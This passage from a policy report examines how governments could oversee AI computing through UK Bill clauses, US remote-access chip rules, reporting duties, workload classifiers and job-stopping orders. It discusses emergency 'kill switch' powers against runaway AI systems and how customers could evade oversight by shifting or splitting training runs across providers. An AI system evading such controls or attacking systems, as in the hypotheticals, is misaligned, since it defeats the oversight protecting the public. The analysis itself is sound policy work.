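Clause 43 would let the Secretary of State give directions to regulated companies. One of the government's own amendments describes the direction powers as being for "particular circumstances involving a risk to national security interests". The minister could also give directions to the regulators under clause 53, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 53* (2026), a transcript of the committee debate. Clause 43 does not require a Judicial Commissioner's approval, but Parliament should see more of the directions than it does of technical capability notices. The shadow minister Ben Spencer still pressed the government on whether "some mechanism of Parliament" could scrutinise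 directions that ministers had redacted, and he raised the subject again on a point of order at a later sitting, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026).

In August 2026 the government proposed adding directions about vendors, including a possible ban on buying from risky ones (Woollacott, 2026, *UK gov floats new essential services measures*). This would extend the approach it used against Huawei beyond telecommunications. If it applied to data centres, ministers could restrict the chips or software inside them. But the power would still cover what a provider buys, and ministers worried about AI are more likely to care about whom the provider serves.

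Whether a minister could use clause 43 to stop an AI job depends on what the job was doing, because the Bill is about protecting network and information systems. A direction to disconnect a model running in Cardiff would fit that purpose well if the model were attacking a hospital's computers. If officials merely thought a model in training was too capable, no system would be under attack, and the developer could argue that the minister was using a cyber security law to regulate AI.

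Some members of both Houses evidently thought the Bill did not go far enough. At report stage in the Commons, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed regulations giving ministers "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres, or AI systems in them, in an "AI security or operational emergency". The campaign group ControlAI published the text in *Alex Sobel's amendment*. In the Lords, the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones proposed a similar power, which he called a "vital safety net" against a "runaway system" (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*). Mondaq reports that the government resisted his amendment, replying that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off".

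That reply makes a fair point about models running abroad, which an order to a British data centre would not affect. It doesn't settle whether clause 43 already covers an emergency in a British data centre, and a minister who thought it did could simply have said so.

The government has since moved towards requiring companies to report incidents. HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026) reports that on 12 October 2026 the government said it would explore strengthening parts of the Bill against AI risks and look at how companies could report near misses. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that a week later it tabled an amendment to help it understand how AI cyber security incidents happen, with details to follow in secondary legislation. A provider might then have to tell the government when an AI system in its data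 centre had attacked something, but it would not have to report that a customer was training one.

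## Which model suits oversight of AI computing?

A public, industry-wide duty is the better basis for overseeing large-scale AI computing, because most oversight features fail if customers can move to a provider that doesn't have them. Orders to individual companies work better for stopping a particular job, or for handling a provider that has unusual systems or breaks the rules. No country has run either kind of scheme for AI for long, so this judgement rests on published proposals, simple arithmetic and experience with telecommunications.

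### What researchers and legislators have proposed

The early proposals all used general rules. In 2023 Egan and Heim proposed that the US government set a threshold for computing use, adjust it as AI developed, and tell every provider which records to keep and which high-risk customers to report. They also wanted the government to seek similar schemes abroad.

Heim and colleagues extended the idea in 2024 to their four roles for providers. They suggested that in many cases providers should keep records themselves and hand them over only under an existing legal power such as a warrant. For very large training runs, regulators might require providers to report without being asked. Keeping records until a warrant arrives resembles the way the notice regimes separate capability from the authority to access data, but the duty to keep them would apply to every provider. Heim and colleagues call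 their scheme targeted because it would affect only the few customers able to build the most advanced models.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, since revoked, also covered providers as a class. It required reports from those with clusters (groups of linked chips) capable of more than 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second and networking faster than 100 gigabits a second. At 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second per chip, a cluster would need more than 100,000 chips to exceed the computing threshold. Ansari takes the order as evidence that such reporting is administratively workable, but adds that the order provided no independent way to check the reports.

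American proposals about providers have since moved towards export controls. The Commerce Department had long held that renting out computing power was not an export, so a Chinese company that couldn't buy an advanced chip could rent one. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to CM Trade Law's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill would let the department regulate remote access to controlled items. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) notes that the department would decide later which items and countries to cover.

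The Senate's version covers only the rental of basic infrastructure. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from an AI policy institute, recommends including managed platforms, because companies can train models on those too. A milder bill from June 2026, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026).

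In November 2026, without waiting for Congress, the Commerce Department released an interim rule on exported American chips that data centres abroad use to serve companies based in Macau or in a group of 22 countries that includes China and Russia. Anyone who knows that chips are going to such a data centre needs a licence if the data centre will give those companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", the department's measure of chip power. That is about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to a TechCrunch estimate in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

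National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule still applies after the sale. If a data centre abroad later starts serving one of these companies above the threshold, its operator needs authorisation. Chip suppliers must also keep records of the data centre's customer checks and treat missing information as a red flag to resolve before they go ahead.

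The department may not have the legal power to do all this. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that officials had supported the Remote Access Security Act, which has not become law, apparently because they thought they needed it. Members of Congress now want to add chip controls to the annual defence bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of the texts would permanently ban Chinese access to the most advanced chips, whether by purchase or remotely.

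Other American bills put duties on the developers of AI models. The FRONTIER Act would require companies that train the largest models to write risk plans, report incidents and accept outside review (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Representative Pramila Jayapal has published a framework, not yet a bill, that would let a company own AI infrastructure or AI systems but not both (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies*, 2026). If that became law, developers could no longer escape rules on compute providers by running their own data centres.

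None of these proposals would subject compute providers to technical capability notices, and nobody appears to have argued in print for doing so. The comparison that follows is therefore this report's own argument.

The closest American equivalent is the "is informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department tells a named company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The November rule adds a new power to send these letters. The Secretary of Commerce has already sent one to the AI developer Anthropic, requiring a licence to export its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to foreign nationals. Anthropic shut off access to the models, but IAPS could not tell whether the letter covered using them over the internet. Unlike a notice, the letter did not require the company to build anything. Its vagueness is still a reason for caution, because precision is supposed to be the advantage of writing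 to one company.

### How concentrated AI computing is

Notices would be most attractive if a few companies held nearly all the computing power. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* reports that Google alone holds about a quarter of the AI computing power sold since 2022.

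These figures measure how many chips companies own, including chips they don't rent to customers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that Google divides its chips between its own AI research, its other businesses and its cloud customers. Meta uses its own chips and has signed deals to rent more. The estimates also miss some owners and convert different chips into a common unit that only roughly reflects how useful each chip is.

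The figures are also global, so they overstate how much computing one government could control. A British minister who sent notices to all five companies would have effective orders over less than 71% of the world's AI computing, because most of it is in other countries and UK courts can enforce only some notices abroad. A government needs to know what share of computing its orders can affect, but nobody publishes that figure for the UK or Australia.

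### A worked example

Suppose a country has twenty compute providers. Three together hold 70% of the capacity, seven hold 25% and ten hold 5%. Complying costs each company $10 million for staff, software and testing, whatever its size. All the companies are equally busy, so each company's share of the work equals its share of the capacity.

| Option | Companies that pay | Work covered | Total fixed cost | Cost per percentage point covered |
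|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notices to the three largest | 3 | 70% | $30 million | $0.43 million |
| The same notices, if a fifth of their work moves away | 3 | 56% | $30 million | $0.54 million |
| A duty that exempts the ten smallest | 10 | 95% | $100 million | $1.05 million |
| A duty on all twenty | 20 | 100% | $200 million | $2 million |

Notices cost the least per percentage point of coverage, even after some work moves away. Extending the requirement to the seven middle-sized companies costs another $70 million and adds 25 percentage points, or 39 if a fifth of the work would otherwise have moved. Including the ten smallest companies would cost $100 million for the last 5 points, so exempting them makes sense.

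The duty falls more heavily on the middle-sized companies. They average 3.6% of the capacity each, against 23.3% for each of the three largest, so the same $10 million cost is about six and a half times as high per unit of capacity. Over time this could help the three largest companies grow at the expense of the middle-sized ones. The government could reduce this burden by paying part of the cost, as it does with notices.

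The 56% figure assumes that the other companies have room for the work that moves, and they may not. Suppose the country has 100 units of computing capacity and all twenty companies are 80% full. The three largest have 70 units of capacity and do 56 units of work, of which a fifth, or 11.2 units, would move. The other seventeen have 30 units of capacity and already use 24, so they can take only 6. The three largest would then still do 50 of the country's 80 units of work, or 62.5%. Coverage could later fall further if the other companies build more data centres.

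But the total amount of work covered can be misleading, because the customers most likely to move are those who want to avoid oversight. Suppose these customers account for 1% of all work, or 0.8 points. Two of the seven middle-sized companies would have room for all of it. If the customers moved there, the notices would still cover about 69% of the country's computing, but none of the work the government most wanted to find.

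Under the duty, the same customers could go only to the ten smallest companies, each with about 0.1 points of free space, and would have to spread their work across at least eight of them. That would be awkward for training a large model, which Heim and colleagues point out generally requires chips in the same place. Even a small exempt group carries some risk, because uncovered companies could make room by raising prices until ordinary customers left. A better exemption would apply only to companies with no cluster large enough for a reportable job, whatever their size. The threshold in Executive Order 14110 measured clusters in this way.

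The example leaves out foreign providers, which customers can switch to under either model. An industry-wide duty gives customers a stronger reason to go abroad because they cannot avoid oversight at home. Losing customers who would move only for that reason is acceptable, but it means a national scheme is not enough on its own.

### Which features suit a common duty

Identity checks suit an industry-wide mandate because, if only the largest companies check their customers, someone they turn away can go to a company that doesn't.

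Training reports need a duty that applies to all providers even more, because a customer may spread its work across several providers, none of which sees all of it. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes audits that calculate each customer's total operations from its chip-hours, adjusted for the fraction of peak speed achieved. For example, a customer that runs 10,000 chips for 30 days, each with a peak of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, performs about 1.04 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations if the chips average 40% of their peak.

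That is just above the EU's 10<sup>25</sup> threshold. If the customer divided the work equally between three providers, each would record about 3.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations and have nothing to report. The paper therefore concludes that providers would probably need a way to share information. A secret notice to one provider would not reveal the other two-thirds of the work. Competitors may reasonably object to sharing their customer lists with one another, so it would be better for a regulator to add up the figures.

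It is too early to require every provider to install a workload classifier, or to cut off customers because of its results. Gargiulo and Kulp measured 97% accuracy, but large training jobs are rare. If a provider runs 10,000 jobs a month and 100 are reportable, a classifier that is 97% accurate on both kinds of job would find 97 of the 100. It would also wrongly flag 297 of the other 9,900, so about three-quarters of its alerts would be mistakes. A regulator could handle 297 false alerts by asking the customers what they were doing.

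An individual order suits this stage better, because officials could test a classifier with one provider on its own hardware. They should ask for a voluntary trial before ordering one. Individual orders may also be needed where a provider sells computing environments that it cannot see into. Heim and colleagues thought in 2024 that checking details such as which data a customer trained on would need direct access to the customer's code and data, or further research into ways for customers to prove such details without revealing their code or data.

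The law should require every large provider to be able to stop one job without disturbing its other customers, and to test this ability regularly. Stopping a job should require an individual order that is approved by a judge, names the customer and sets an end date. Anthropic's draft federal bill for AI developers takes a similar approach, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Under the bill, the Commerce Department could halt a model only by asking a federal judge, and only for a near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people.

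The provider's own staff should carry out the order. If officials had a remote switch, a hacker who took it over could cut off the computing that hospitals and banks rent from the same provider. CALEA has a comparable safeguard for wiretaps.

Location verification also works best as a common condition that makers attach to chips when they sell them, because a smuggler would otherwise choose a seller that did not check. Lau and colleagues report Nvidia's announcement that it will require some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are. That is a start, but a company that loses sales by enforcing its own condition has a reason to be lenient. A government could use an individual order when a buyer's answers don't make sense.

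### When secrecy helps

Secrecy helps police in a wiretap case because they want the suspect to keep talking. A government overseeing AI usually wants developers to know about the oversight, because a secret measure cannot deter anyone. If developers know that every large provider reports training runs above a threshold, some will decide against an illegal run, and the rest will report accurately because a false figure is easier to catch.

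Keeping notices secret would do little to stop customers from avoiding the providers that receive them. A minister who could send only a few notices would obviously choose the largest providers, so cautious customers would avoid those anyway. Secrecy is more useful for details such as which power signals a classifier relies on, because a customer that knew them could disguise its work. A government can withhold those details without hiding that it uses a classifier.

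Secret orders make it even harder to reassure other states. If Britain told China that no company in Britain was training a model above an agreed size, notices that China could not see would give it little reason to believe the claim. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would record traffic on an AI cluster's network connections so that both sides could check it later. The design covers only clusters that a state has declared, so someone would still have to show that the list was complete. A public duty on every large provider would help more with that than a handful of notices.

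Secret orders could also harm providers. Heim and colleagues warn that oversight could make it harder for American providers to sell abroad, including to foreign governments. A foreign ministry renting British machines would worry more about a secret order whose contents it could only guess than about a published duty to report chip-hours.

However, a public rule can take effect before companies can comment on it. The American rule of November 2026 was due to take effect on publication, with 60 days for comments afterwards, and some operators would have only 90 days to obtain a licence.

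### When two countries' orders conflict

The November rule could create conflicts for data centres that have never dealt with the US government. Suppose the company near Cardiff rents part of its cluster to a firm whose owners are in Beijing. British investigators suspect the firm of theft and order the Cardiff company to say nothing about it to anyone. The American chip supplier then asks who owns the Cardiff company's customers, as the US rule requires. If the company won't answer, the supplier must treat the silence as a red flag and may have to stop deliveries. The company could not tell the supplier that the British order was the reason for its silence.

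A conflict over suspension would be more dangerous. One government might order a provider to stop an AI system immediately, while another ordered it to keep the system running because a hospital depended on it.

The simplest rule would give the country where the chips are the final say on stopping a job, since its police and courts can reach the building. But a country could then protect developers that its neighbours wanted to stop. The US rule avoids that problem by applying to American chips wherever they go, but it imposes American law on companies abroad. A workable agreement between allies might leave suspension to the host country while requiring all of them to report large customers to one another. It would also need a contact available at any hour, because ministries would not have time to settle a dispute while a system was attacking someone.

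### What a notice regime for compute would need

Even with a public duty, a government would need some power over individual providers. The British and Australian records suggest what a law should include:

1. **A purpose that covers AI risks.** Neither country's notices clearly cover a lawful developer whose model becomes dangerous, so the law should state which AI risks justify an order.
2. **A public list of narrow obligations.** The UK's 2018 Regulations stop ministers from inventing obligations in private, which is a strength, but their item on encryption is too broad. "Report chip-hours" and "stop a named job" should be separate items.
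3. **No overlap with the public duty.** Australia keeps carriers' standing interception duties out of its capability notices. A similar bar would stop a minister from secretly setting a lower reporting threshold for one provider.
4. **A threshold based on computing power.** The UK's threshold counts users, so it would spare the Cardiff company most obligations despite its 10,000 chips.
5. **A technical assessment before the order, with binding force on security.** Australia holds its assessment at the right time, but ministers in both countries can reject the technical advice they receive.
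6. **A judge who hears both sides and decides afresh.** The UK's judge carries out a limited review and need not hear the company first, and Australia requires no judge at all.
7. **A precise ban on access to customers' work.** Australia's ban on systemic weaknesses is valuable but vague. A compute law could be more concrete and forbid any order for access to a customer's code, training data or model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model.
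8. **Payment of reasonable costs.** Australia's default rule is a better model than the UK's, and payment matters more for a middle-sized provider than for Amazon.
9. **Public notice that an order exists.** The Home Office's refusal to confirm Apple's notice failed in the tribunal. Governments should publish totals of orders, as Australia does for its police, and of the consultations that precede them.
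10. **Challenges that survive a replacement order.** Apple had to start its case again after the Home Office reportedly issued a new order. A court should be able to rule on the old order and the new one together.
11. **A defence for companies caught between two laws, and talks between governments first.** Australia's defence is only partial, and the UK's notice sections have none. In Apple's case, diplomacy appears to have narrowed the demand only after the company had withdrawn its feature from Britain.
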